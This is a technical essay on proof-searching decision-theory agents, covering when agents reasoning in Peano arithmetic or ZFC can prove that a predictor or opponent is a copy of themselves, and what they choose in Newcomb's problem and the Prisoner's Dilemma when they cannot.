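def one(): return 1
```

PA proves `one()==1` in a few lines. If the agent also proved `one()==agent()` with budget to spare, it would have a short proof of its own action, which is impossible. The agent therefore can't recognize `one()`, although no program is easier to read. (The example does not come from the literature. It also concerns only the original problem: with `one()` as the predictor, the world program would be different, and the agent would search for different theorems.)

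The agent can recognize programs whose work resembles its own. Suppose `agent()` keeps only the best theorem it has found so far, while `agent2()` runs the same search but lists every theorem it finds and picks the best at the end. PA can prove by induction that after any number of strings, the theorem `agent()` has kept is the best one on the list. Both programs therefore return the same action, and PA can prove this without determining which action it is. The proof's length depends on the two source codes and not on the number of strings, because the budget appears in the proof only as a written number. Raising the budget from 1,000 characters to 1,000,000 adds three digits wherever the proof mentions it, but multiplies the number of strings by 30⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰.

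Small changes can make this method fail. A predictor that runs the same search with twice the budget examines proofs that the agent never reaches, and one of them might show that a better outcome is available. Ruling this out by arguing that the axioms are sound, so that both programs find only the two easy theorems and return 1, again determines the output, so the proof won't fit in the agent's budget. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post made the general point that an agent with finite resources may be able to prove different things about two programs that compute the same function.

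### Policies that must match on every input

Two halting statements are enough to prove that two policies agree on any single input. No finite run establishes that they agree on every input, so that claim is not a halting statement, and incompleteness can hide a copy, as it does with `f_pa`.

If two policies always halt but differ on some input, a search through the inputs will find the difference and halt. PA proves every true statement that a program halts, so it proves that the policies differ. An agent that could search PA's proofs forever would eventually identify every non-copy that always halts, but because PA is incomplete, for some copies it would never find a proof either way.

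Non-copies that don't always halt can escape as well. Let M be a machine that never halts although PA does not prove this, and consider another made-up program:

```
def f_stuck(n):
    run M until it halts
    return f(n)
```

`f_stuck` never returns anything, so it isn't a copy of `f`. But PA can prove that it would be one if M halted. A PA proof that `f_stuck` is not a copy would therefore give a PA proof that M never halts, and no such proof exists.

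Limiting the inputs makes policies like programs without input. If the rules of a game allow only opponents with at most a million characters of source code, sameness on all allowed inputs follows from a finite list of halting statements, and PA proves it whenever it is true. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, the list has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, so a proof that checks them one by one is infeasible.

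### An agent with a halting oracle

Sameness can fail to be a halting statement even for agents that take no input. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that has no proof budget. UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents formalize. The agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Slepnev objected that a proof budget is an arbitrary constant, which nothing in the world program determines. Searching without a limit or an oracle is no better, since the agent might stop at a misleading theorem before it reaches the useful one.

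The world U and the agent A can both call the oracle. A uses it only to find out whether a theory S, such as PA, proves a given statement, by asking whether an exhaustive search for a proof would ever end. Its algorithm is:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such u, break down.
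3. Return the action with the largest u.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Because the agent does whatever S proves it will not do, a sound S never proves that the agent avoids a particular action. In Newcomb's problem, S proves that taking one box implies a payoff of 1,000,000. If S also proved that taking one box implies a payoff of 42, the two theorems together would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent would then return 1 in the first step, and S would have proved a falsehood. If S is sound, the agent therefore finds only the easy theorems in step 2 and takes one box.

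The statement "A() = 1" is true and A takes no input, yet S has no proof of it of any length. For an ordinary program, S could check the run step by step. But A's run includes the oracle's answers that S has no proof of A() ≠ 1 and no proof of A() ≠ 2, and S cannot prove either answer. Each answer is a universal claim that no number encodes such a proof. Each also implies that S is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, and S cannot prove its own consistency.

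Slepnev's post originally said that an agent playing chicken would make S inconsistent, but readers objected that S may be unable to prove what the agent did. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of A() ≠ 2 and finds none, then finds a proof of A() ≠ 1 and returns 1. To prove A() = 1, S would have to prove that it has no proof of A() ≠ 2. S has therefore proved a false statement but may still be consistent, so Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

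The one-line program `one()` is also a copy of this agent. For the agent with a budget, a proof of this exists but exceeds the budget. S cannot prove it for the oracle agent, because S would then prove A() = 1 and therefore A() ≠ 2, which would make the agent return 2. A stronger theory can prove the equivalence. One commenter observed that if S is PA, the argument that A returns 1 is probably valid in something like ZFC, which proves that PA is sound.

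S can still prove that two outputs match by comparing structure, even if it can't determine either output. Slepnev briefly argued otherwise in the comments, in a discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and a program B that cooperates if S proves A() = B(). The argument was that S can't prove A() = B() because it can't prove that A won't play chicken. A reader replied that the same reasoning would imply that S can't prove A() = A(), which it obviously can, and Slepnev withdrew the argument. For Newcomb's problem, Slepnev thought it was enough for S to prove that the oracle gives identical answers to identical questions.

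S can even prove something about what differently written oracle agents have in common. Slepnev worked out when such an agent plays chicken on a, the first action it inspects:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a, then A returns a. S can verify this from A's code.
2. If S proves A() ≠ a, then S also proves that it has this proof, because the existence of a proof is a halting statement.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give a proof in S of A() = a, so S is inconsistent.

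In the other direction, an inconsistent S proves everything, including A() ≠ a, so the agent plays chicken on its first action exactly if S is inconsistent. A commenter showed that agents with two actions play chicken on the second exactly if S is consistent but S with the added axiom Con(S) is not. None of this depends on the rest of an agent's code, so if one of these agents plays chicken, they all do. S can't prove that none of them does, since that would again require proving its own consistency.

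### A finite version of the gap

Can a copy be as hard to recognize as `f_pa` for an agent with a budget, although a proof exists? Fix a number N, and let the copy look only for short contradictions:

```
def f_capped(n):
    if n encodes a PA proof of "0 = 1" with at most N symbols: return other(f(n))
    return f(n)
```

As before, `other` swaps the two actions and PA proves that `f` always halts. `f_capped` is then a copy of `f` exactly if PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most N symbols. Logicians call this a finite consistency statement, here written Con_PA(N). Only finitely many strings have at most N symbols, so if PA is consistent, it proves Con_PA(N) for every particular N. It also proves in a few lines that Con_PA(N) is equivalent to `f_capped` being a copy of `f`. The agent therefore recognizes the copy if its budget allows a proof of Con_PA(N) plus those extra lines.

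Checking every string separately makes the proof exponentially long in N, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound in 1979 and asked whether polynomial length would suffice. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that it does, for PA and ZF among other theories. Together, their results say that there are a number ε > 0 and a polynomial p such that

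N^ε ≤ length of the shortest PA proof of Con_PA(N) ≤ p(N).

The lower bound adapts Gödel's argument to proofs of limited length. When a theory T proves a sentence in m symbols, T can also prove that such a proof exists, by checking it. In a later account, *Goedel's Second* (Friedman, 2017), the bound depends on h(m), the number of symbols this second proof takes.

1. Construct a sentence A that is true exactly if T has no proof of A with at most m symbols.
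2. Suppose T did prove A in m symbols. Then T would prove, with a few more symbols, that it has no such proof. It would also prove, in h(m) symbols, that it has one. So T would reach a contradiction within roughly h(m) symbols.
3. If T has no contradiction that short, then every proof of A is longer than m symbols.
4. T can carry out this reasoning briefly, so it has a short proof that Con_T(h(m)) implies A. A proof of Con_T(h(m)) well below m symbols would therefore yield a proof of A with at most m symbols, which contradicts step 3.

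A proof of Con_T(N) thus needs about m symbols, where h(m) = N. If h squares its input, the bound is the square root of N. Friedman's argument of 1979 used the checking step twice and arrived at the fourth root. Friedman now expects h(m) to be only slightly larger than m, perhaps by a logarithmic factor, which would bring the bound close to N. Pudlák had obtained a bound of order N/(log N)² in 1987, for proofs that may introduce a name for any object they have shown to exist. (The bounded version of Löb's theorem also has to account for the length of proofs about proofs.)

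The upper bound comes from an argument that can be carried out in PA for proofs up to a given length, but not in general. ZFC's proof that PA is consistent needs a definition of truth for all arithmetic sentences, which PA does not have. But a proof with at most N symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for those, as Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). One can then prove in PA, for each length from 0 to N in turn, that proofs of that length contain only true formulas. The length of each part of the argument is polynomial in N.

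Pudlák's method also narrows the estimate for Slepnev's agent. The argument that the agent takes one box relies on the truth of the winning theorem, whose proof fits within the agent's budget of L symbols. With truth definitions for formulas of that size, PA should be able to prove `agent()==1` in a number of symbols polynomial in L, though this is not a published theorem. The proof would be far shorter than a record of the run, but still too long for the agent to find with any of its budget left.

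### What one more axiom saves

A theory that proves Con(PA) also has a short proof of Con_PA(N). Con(PA) is the general statement that no PA proof of any length ends in 0 = 1, and substituting N for the variable gives Con_PA(N). N takes about log N digits to write in binary, so Pudlák gives the length of the proof as logarithmic in N.

With a proof of the same length, PA can prove a similar-looking statement, that a PA proof of Con_PA(N) exists. The argument is in Pudlák's 1998 chapter. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, the check of all short strings succeeds. The agent may therefore be able to prove within its budget that PA proves `f_capped` is a copy, even though that PA proof doesn't fit in the budget. Any proof that leads from "PA proves `f_capped` is a copy" to "`f_capped` is a copy" must then be long, because a short one could be combined with the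 agent's first proof to give a short proof that `f_capped` is a copy.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 1,000,000 symbols and N = 10¹⁴. Suppose also that the lower bound is exactly the square root of N, although Friedman regards the situation with actual numbers as unclear. The shortest PA proof of Con_PA(N) then has at least 10⁷ symbols, ten times the budget, so the agent misses the copy. Another agent has the same budget but reasons in PA+1, which is PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom. It only has to write down N, which has 47 binary digits, and carry out a few routine steps. That should take no more than a few thousand symbols, so this agent recognizes the copy.

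Raising the first agent's budget to 10⁷ or even 10⁸ symbols helps little, because adding two digits to N multiplies the required budget by at least ten and makes `f_capped` only two characters longer. A programmer can also write N as 10^(10^100), which takes a few characters and puts the PA proof beyond any physical computer. Pudlák proves more generally that if N = F(n), where F is an increasing function that PA proves halts on every input and whose values are easy to verify, then the shortest PA proof has at least F(n)^δ symbols for some fixed δ > 0, while the shortest PA+1 proof has on the order of log n.

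Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding any axiom PA does not already prove, not only a consistency axiom, shortens some PA proofs by more than any computable function can bound. A copy hidden only by the length of the proof may therefore be easier to identify by adding an axiom than by searching longer, even though the old axioms would eventually suffice.

The copy can also look for contradictions in a theory stronger than the agent's own. If it searches for ZFC proofs of 0 = 1 with at most N symbols, PA still proves the sameness for each N, provided ZFC is consistent, but the PA proofs may be much longer than before. Pudlák conjectures that their length can't be polynomial in N whenever the theory the copy examines proves the agent's theory consistent, as ZFC does for PA. This is unproved, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits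 of Uniform Resolution* (2025) also records a weaker conjecture that no algorithm constructs the required proofs in polynomial time when the copy examines the agent's theory plus the statement that this theory is consistent. This could hold even if short proofs exist.

An axiom that PA can't prove does not always have this effect. Freund and Pakhomov studied a weakened consistency statement for PA, in which the part of PA with induction only for formulas up to complexity x is consistent if a certain extremely fast-growing function halts on x. PA can't prove this statement, but if the copy searches for contradictions in PA with the statement added, the PA proofs of sameness stay polynomially long. So the agent may need only a moderately larger budget even when the copy searches a theory stronger than the agent's.

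The table lists what can prevent an agent from proving a true claim of sameness, assuming that its theory is sound and includes PA.

| Agent or policy | Form of the claim that a program is a copy | What can hide the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a proof budget that takes no input and halts | Two halting statements with the same result | Length only |
| Policy with finitely many possible inputs | Finite list of halting statements | Length only |
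| Policy that must match `f_capped` | Finite consistency statement | Length only |
| Policy on all inputs, when the theory proves that both programs halt | Universal claim with checkable instances | Incompleteness or length |
| Policy on all inputs, when halting is itself in question | Universal claim that both programs halt and agree | Incompleteness or length |
| Agent with a halting oracle | Combination of halting statements and claims that no proof exists | Incompleteness only |

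## What does the agent choose when it cannot prove that a copy is a copy?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that fails to recognize a copy of itself usually takes both boxes and gets 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. In `world2()`, the second box holds 1,000,000 unless `agent2()` returns 2, and `agent()` gets the first box's 1,000 as well by returning 2. An agent must return something even if it finds no useful proof about the predictor, so how it comes to take both boxes depends on which theorems it looks for.

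Suppose that `agent2()` returns the same action as `agent()`, but the proof does not fit in the agent's budget. For instance, `agent2()` might look for a PA proof of 0 = 1 with at most N symbols, for some enormous N, before calling `agent()`. Suppose also that the agent cannot work out what `agent2()` returns, even if it assumes that it takes a particular action itself. The posts that propose the designs below do not work through this case, but the calculations are short.

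### An agent that needs exact utilities

Slepnev's original agent looks for theorems of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world2()==U`". If `agent()` is 1, `world2()` returns 0 or 1,000,000. If `agent()` is 2, it returns 1,000 or 1,001,000. The agent cannot prove which value either choice leads to, so its search ends without any outcomes to compare.

When a reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* asked what the agent should do if its search found nothing, Slepnev suggested returning a random action or zero. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), which Slepnev wrote as cousin_it, gives a later version of the algorithm that lets the agent choose any action. The default action determines the payoff, because the copy returns whatever the agent returns. An agent that defaults to both boxes gets 1,000, and one that defaults to one box gets 1,000,000. Returning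 zero earns the same as returning 1, because the code only checks whether each program returns 2. A pseudorandom default gets one of these two payoffs, averaging 500,500 if both actions are equally likely.

So this agent can still get the million, but only by luck. cousin_it calls a decision problem fair if every action provably implies some outcome, and notes that these are exactly the problems in which the method obviously gives the right answer. By this standard, `world2()` is fair only to an agent with a large enough budget, although its code is the same for every agent.

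A commenter under Slepnev's post proposed a more cautious default for games with two actions. The agent plays minimax, choosing the action with the better worst case, unless there is a proof that the other action yields more. In `world2()`, the worst case is 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both and gets 1,000.

### Lower bounds and differences

Abram Demski, commenting on cousin_it's post, suggested that the agent look for lower bounds on utility instead of exact values. It then nearly always has something to compare. Two bounds are easy to prove here, and neither requires any knowledge of `agent2()`:

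- `agent()==1` implies that `world2()` is at least 0.
- `agent()==2` implies that `world2()` is at least 1,000.

The agent takes both boxes. Its copy does the same, which leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets only the guaranteed 1,000. With a proof of `agent2()==agent()`, the first bound would have risen to 1,000,000, and the agent would have taken one box and received 999,000 more. Demski expected lower bounds to work in many more cases than exact values. That is plausible, but here they give the agent a definite argument for the action with the lower payoff, where it would otherwise have used an arbitrary default.

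A missed copy does no harm if the agent recognizes another copy on which enough money depends. Suppose two predictors each put 500,000 in the second box if they forecast one-boxing, and the agent recognizes only one of them. The lower bounds are 500,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. The agent takes one box, the missed copy does the same, and the agent gets the full million. The missed copy would matter only if less than 1,000 depended on the recognized one.

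An agent can also compare two actions without bounding the utility of either. In the post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012), the agent can act on a proof that if action x implies utility u and action y implies utility v, then u is greater than v. This can't be an ordinary implication that holds for all numbers u and v, because the agent takes only one of the actions. The implication about the other action has a false premise, so it is true for any number.

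A comment under the post gives a version that works. The agent evaluates the world program and substitutes a variable for any call that takes too long. In `world2()`, let x be the resulting amount in the second box. Taking only that box pays x and taking both pays x + 1,000, so taking both is better for every value of x, which decision theorists call a dominance argument. The agent and its copy each take both boxes, so x is 0 and the agent gets 1,000. If the agent had proved `agent2()==agent()`, it could have replaced one call with the other before comparing, and x would have been 1,000,000 for one box and 0 for both.

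### The missed copy as a fixed fact

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the argument with x to justify taking both boxes. CDT evaluates an action by what the action causes and holds everything else fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses p for the probability that the second box is full. The predictor has already made its forecast, so in CDT p is the same for both actions. Taking only the second box is worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. A proof-searching agent has no concept of causation, but it also holds a missed copy's output fixed, because no theorem connects that output with its own.

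The 2012 post explains the resemblance by dividing the agent into three parts. A Simulator runs a function for up to L steps to find out what it returns. A Correlator compares the code of two functions and searches for a proof of length up to P that they return the same value. An Executive divides resources between them and picks the action. According to the post, removing the Correlator leaves CDT. Simulation can't replace the Correlator, however large L is, because an agent that simulates itself has to simulate its own simulation, and so on without end. Without a Correlator, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

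A reader asked whether this agent would pick one call at random as "myself" if the world program called the same function twice. The post's author answered that both calls would count as the agent's own action, and that even CDT would cooperate. The problem arises when the second call is to a function with a different name, even if the source code is identical.

An agent with a Correlator still reasons causally about every program that the Correlator fails to link to the agent.

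Simulating the predictor can make matters worse. In the post's example, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent and forecasts two-boxing unless it can prove one-boxing. If the Simulator runs this predictor first, the agent learns the forecast, treats it as settled and takes both boxes. The post's author expects an Executive that starts with small values of L and P to prove the two programs equal before that happens. This is doubtful, because the proof must show that the agent's longer search won't find anything the predictor's shorter search misses.

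### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a missed copy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works out the causal argument for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, which is 1 more for any p. An agent that compares differences therefore defects if it has failed to prove that its opponent is a copy. An agent that compares lower bounds also defects, since cooperating guarantees only 0 and defecting guarantees 1. The copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 2.

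The agent that needs exact utilities again falls back on its default. If the default is to cooperate, it and its copy get 2 each, but it gets 0 against any defector whose code it can't analyze. (Programs designed for the purpose can reach cooperation without proving that they are the same.)

The loss can be much larger. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two psychological twins get 1,000,000 each if both cooperate and 1,000 each if both defect. If they defect because they fail to recognize each other as copies, each gets 999,000 less.

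Many causal decision theorists would not count this as a mistake. According to Soares and Fallenstein, these theorists consider it rational to defect even against a known perfect copy, because the copy's move does not depend causally on one's own. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, but they accept causal decision theory's answer in one case. If a programmer can change one player's code between the copying and the game, the programmer should make that player defect. But a programmer who writes the code that both players will run should make it cooperate.

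### Errors in one direction

An agent whose axioms are sound fails to recognize some copies but never mistakes a different program for a copy. This protects it in games, because an opponent cannot get it to cooperate merely by resembling it. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* derives a similar guarantee for a program that decides whether to cooperate based on proofs about its opponent. Such a program cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it.

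In Newcomb's problem, however, soundness rules out the error with the smaller loss. An agent that mistook an unrelated predictor for a copy would leave the first box behind and lose 1,000, whatever the forecast was. An agent that missed a real copy would lose 999 times as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent would lose 1 by making either error.

The two games would therefore call for different amounts of evidence if the agent could act on probabilities. Let q be the probability that the other program is a copy, and suppose that otherwise its output has nothing to do with the agent's. Taking one box is better if

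999,000q > 1,000(1 − q),

that is, if q is greater than 1 in 1,000. Cooperating is better if q is greater than 1 in 2. The proof-searching agent asks for a proof in both games. Soares and Fallenstein consider it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that is guaranteed to make the same move 90% of the time, and with their payoffs cooperating is then worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. An agent that looks only for proofs that the moves are equal can't use such a guarantee.

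Before it chooses, the agent may be unable to prove whether a program is a copy, both when the program is a copy and when it is unrelated. If the agent treated every such program as a copy, it would choose wrongly against the unrelated ones, where taking both boxes is better.

### Which sameness should guide the choice?

The agent chooses based on what it can prove, but its payoff depends on what the copy returns. Decision theorists have used each of these as a starting point to define what an agent's choice affects.

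In the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai starts from actual sameness. Let S be the agent's program and S′ a different program that always gives the same output. Dai argues that choosing an output for S must also affect any program that calls S′, because the two are logically related. Dai doesn't mention proofs in this argument, but adds that an agent cannot be certain of such consequences, since it does not know every logical truth. Dai leaves them to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" without specifying how it works.

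Yudkowsky and Soares develop a similar view into functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of the mathematical function it computes. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, they give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. On this view, a difference in how someone wrote the predictor gives the agent no reason to choose differently. It would be strange if a useless search for contradictions in `agent2()` made it right to give up 999,000.

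To act on this view, the agent needs to know which parts of the world compute its function. Functional decision theory takes a graph of these dependencies as input. Given a correct graph, the agent takes one box against a copy that it could not identify from its axioms, but only because whoever drew the graph had already recognized the copy. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also concludes that the theory would need something like a formal account of logical causality.

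Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses a second route to formalization, proof search, which needs no graph. Demski regarded this as one of its attractions. Nobody has to locate the agent within the world program, and the agent treats provably equivalent programs as copies of itself "with no fuss". The algorithm contains no special rule about copies, and the search can use the equation `agent2()==agent()` like any other theorem. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov calls this ambient control. On this account, the agent may control the world from anywhere in it, but only through what it can infer from statements about its own decision.

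In 2010, a commenter on Slepnev's post objected that proofs depend on how a program is written. The commenter argued that an agent's preferences should therefore refer to the function the world program computes instead of to the program. Nesov replied that the world program takes no input and so defines a single constant. How the program defines that constant matters, Nesov wrote, "and not at all what that constant is".

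If the agent takes both boxes against its copy, `world2()` returns 1,000, and so does a program that consists only of `return 1000`. If only the value counted, the two programs would be interchangeable and the agent's choice would affect neither. Nesov added that a logical theory, instead of a program, could define the value. The commenter agreed that this removed much of the arbitrariness but pointed out that it still left many deductive systems to choose from. Nesov did not settle that choice, which matters because some copies can be proved to be copies in ZFC but not in PA.

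Truth can't simply replace proof, as another exchange under the same post shows. It began with the world in which an agent believes only true implications and still picks the action that pays 5 instead of 1,000. Someone replied that the distinction between truth and provability might be "the heart of decision theory". The same difficulty arises when the agent can't prove that a copy is a copy. Once the agent has taken both boxes, `agent()==1` is false, so it is true both that `agent()==1` implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that it implies a payoff of 0. The agent can't learn from either implication what it would have got by taking one box.

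Actual sameness has a similar weakness, which a made-up predictor brings out:

```
def two(): return 2
```

With `two()` in place of `agent2()`, the agent proves that the second box is empty, takes both boxes and gets 1,000. It has returned 2, so `two()` is actually the same as the agent. The agent can't prove this with budget to spare, but it loses nothing as a result, because if it had taken one box, `two()` would still have returned 2 and the agent would have got 0.

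Adding the true equation as an axiom has different results in the two cases. If a programmer adds `two()==agent()`, the agent can prove that it returns 2, and therefore that returning 1 implies a payoff of a billion. It returns 1, gets 0 and makes the axiom false. If the programmer adds `agent2()==agent()` for the predictor that looks for contradictions and then calls `agent()`, the agent takes one box, the predictor forecasts this, and the axiom remains true.

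So equal outputs are not enough to make a program follow the agent's choice, and provable equality leaves out some programs that do follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude coincidences in principle. They say two calculators may both happen to be pink without one's color depending on the other's. But they offer no general test that would exclude `two()` and include `agent2()`. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, mentions that some purposes may require a finer notion of algorithm, under which different algorithms can have the same inputs and outputs, but he sets the matter aside.

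Functional decision theory seems to require reasoning about the impossible, since a mathematical function cannot have any output other than the one it has. Kocurek's main argument is that this problem arises only for an agent that is certain which function it computes. Humans rarely are, but artificial agents with access to their source code might be. Missed copies show that such access is not enough for certainty, because an agent can know every line of its own code and of `agent2()` without knowing whether the two compute the same function. On Kocurek's account, an agent that is uncertain which function it computes must include that uncertainty when it calculates expected utility.

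## What can an agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic prove about a copy reasoning in ZFC?

When an agent reasoning in ZFC proves a theorem, a copy reasoning in PA can prove that the theorem is provable in ZFC. But the PA agent cannot prove in general that ZFC's theorems are true, and it can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in ZFC. Both limits matter because a proof-searching agent's action depends on which proofs it finds and which it fails to find. Two agents whose code differs only in their axioms may take the same action even though neither PA nor ZFC proves that they do.

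Unless stated otherwise, the programs in this section have no proof budget, so proof length doesn't matter. Like Slepnev's 2011 agent, they use a halting oracle to determine whether their theory proves a statement. The results assume that ZFC is sound about numbers, which implies that PA is too, since ZFC proves everything PA proves.

### FairBot with two sets of axioms

FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Their version searches for proofs in PA, and changing "PA" to "ZFC" in its code gives a second version.

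The two versions are not copies, because they can act differently against the same opponent. Suppose an opponent asks the oracle whether PA proves 0 = 1, cooperates if the answer is no, and defects otherwise. ZFC proves Con(PA), so the ZFC version proves that this opponent cooperates, and cooperates in return. PA does not prove Con(PA), so the PA version cannot prove this and defects. The opponent cooperates with both, so with the payoffs used earlier the PA version gets 3 and the ZFC version gets 2. An opponent that cooperates unless the 192-state machine for New Foundations halts has the same effect.

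A proof budget doesn't remove the difference between the PA and ZFC versions. Suppose the opponent checks only PA proofs with at most N symbols, so it needs no oracle. For large N, as with `f_capped`, the shortest proof that the opponent cooperates is far shorter in ZFC than in PA. If the agent's own budget falls between those two lengths, the ZFC version cooperates and the PA version defects.

If an opponent treats both versions alike, the ZFC version cooperates whenever the PA version does, because every theorem of PA is also a theorem of ZFC. An opponent that reads code can make the PA version cooperate and the ZFC version defect by cooperating only with the PA version's exact text.

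The versions agree on any problem where both theories prove the relevant theorems. If the opponent always cooperates, each version proves it in a line or two and cooperates, and PA proves that both do so. Both versions defect against an opponent that always defects, but neither PA nor ZFC can prove that their moves match. A FairBot whose theory is inconsistent would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so each version defects if and only if its own theory is consistent. ZFC proves that the PA version defects, but to prove that the ZFC version does too, ZFC would have to prove Con(ZFC), which it can't. PA can't prove that the moves match either, since ZFC would then prove it as well.

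Readers of Slepnev's post *AI cooperation in practice* ran into the same difficulty. Slepnev described a program A that returns 1 (cooperate) if it proves that its output equals its opponent's, and 0 otherwise. The opponent B works the same way but may use a different proof system. A reader asked what A would do against a program that always returns 0. Slepnev answered that A returns 0, because it could return 1 only after proving a false equation. A can't use this argument itself, because the argument assumes that A's proof system is correct.

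Another reader proposed a shortcut for the case in which A has found no proof and is about to return 0. B must then return 0 as well, the reader argued, because B could return 1 only after proving a false equation. Slepnev replied that A cannot infer this without a proof that B's system is correct. If A reasons in ZFC and B in PA, A has that proof. If they exchange theories, it doesn't. (Löb's theorem gives such programs another way to cooperate, which avoids the problem.)

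### What the two theories prove about each other

Variables in PA range only over numbers and those in ZFC only over sets, so comparing the two theories requires a translation. Under the usual convention, stated in *Provability Logic of the Alternative Set Theory* (Jeřábek, 2001), ZFC proves a sentence of arithmetic if it proves that the sentence holds of the set of natural numbers. Below, □φ denotes the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ", and △φ denotes "ZFC proves φ".

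For every sentence φ, PA proves that if φ is provable in PA, then it is provable in ZFC. This is because ZFC proves each of PA's axioms, so a computer can convert any PA proof into a ZFC proof, and PA has enough induction to verify that the conversion always works. Whenever ZFC proves φ, PA also proves that ZFC proves φ, because a search for the proof halts and PA can verify that it does. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA), so PA proves "ZFC proves Con(PA)", although PA doesn't prove Con(PA) itself.

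ZFC proves □φ → φ for every φ, by the same argument that proves Con(PA). Logicians call this collection of statements the local reflection principle for PA. PA has nothing comparable for ZFC, as a short argument from Löb's theorem shows:

1. Suppose PA proves △φ → φ for some sentence φ.
2. PA also proves □φ → △φ, so it proves □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

PA proves "if ZFC proves φ, then φ" only when PA already proves φ. Learning that its ZFC copy has proved a theorem therefore never helps a PA agent prove anything it could not already prove alone.

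| Statement | Does PA prove it? | Does ZFC prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every theorem of PA is a theorem of ZFC | Yes | Yes |
| ZFC proves that PA is consistent | Yes | Yes |
| PA is consistent | No | Yes |
| ZFC is consistent | No | No |
| If PA proves φ, then φ | Only if PA proves φ | For every φ |
| If ZFC proves φ, then φ | Only if PA proves φ | Only if ZFC proves φ |

The two theories also differ in what they can prove about unprovability. Neither can prove that any sentence is unprovable in ZFC, because such a proof would also prove Con(ZFC). For the same reason, PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA. ZFC can prove this for some sentences, including 0 = 1 and Con(PA).

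### Newcomb's problem across two theories

Suppose first that the predictor runs the same code as the agent, including the same axioms. The agent can then replace the predictor's call in the world program with `agent()`, which turns the program into the original Newcomb's problem. This substitution relies only on the fact that a program's output equals itself, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about the output, and its theory doesn't need to prove its own consistency.

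Different axioms block this substitution. The following calculation is not from the literature, but it uses only Slepnev's oracle agent and the facts above. Let `pa_agent()` and `zfc_agent()` be that agent with PA and ZFC, respectively, as its theory. Each faces the original problem, with both calls in the world program running its own version. Each version proves the two easy theorems and returns 1, unless a misleading theorem makes it play chicken and return 2.

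The earlier result about playing chicken shows that a version with theory S returns 2 if and only if S is consistent but S + Con(S) is not. Proving that S + Con(S) is consistent is therefore enough to prove that the version returns 1.

ZFC can prove what the PA version returns. It proves that PA's axioms and Con(PA) are all true, and therefore consistent, so `pa_agent()` returns 1. Neither PA nor ZFC can prove what the ZFC version returns, because a sound theory never proves what its own version of the oracle agent returns.

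Both versions do return 1, so they are actually the same. But neither theory proves `pa_agent()==zfc_agent()`:

1. ZFC proves `pa_agent()==1`.
2. If ZFC also proved that the outputs match, it would prove `zfc_agent()==1`, which is impossible if ZFC is sound.
3. ZFC has all of PA's theorems, so PA does not prove that the outputs match either.

Adding one axiom to PA, the statement that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, is enough to prove that both versions return 1. The weaker axiom Con(ZFC) is enough for the PA version but not for the ZFC version.

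In the next case, the world program is `world2()`, one of the two versions is the predictor, and an agent with the other theory chooses. The agent has the code for all of it and uses Slepnev's oracle algorithm.

If the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor is `pa_agent()`, the agent can prove that the predictor won't derive a misleading theorem. It then proves that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, so the second box is full whatever the agent does. Taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,001,000, so the agent takes both. It has proved what the predictor returns but not that the two outputs match, and the forecast is wrong because the agent reasons in a stronger theory than the predictor.

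If the agent reasons in PA and the predictor is `zfc_agent()`, the agent cannot rule out a misleading ZFC theorem. It can't even find an exact utility for each action. If it could, ZFC could prove which action the agent takes, because ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true, and could then prove the forecast from that action's utility. But ZFC proves neither `zfc_agent()==1` nor `zfc_agent()==2`, so the agent's search fails and it has to use a default action.

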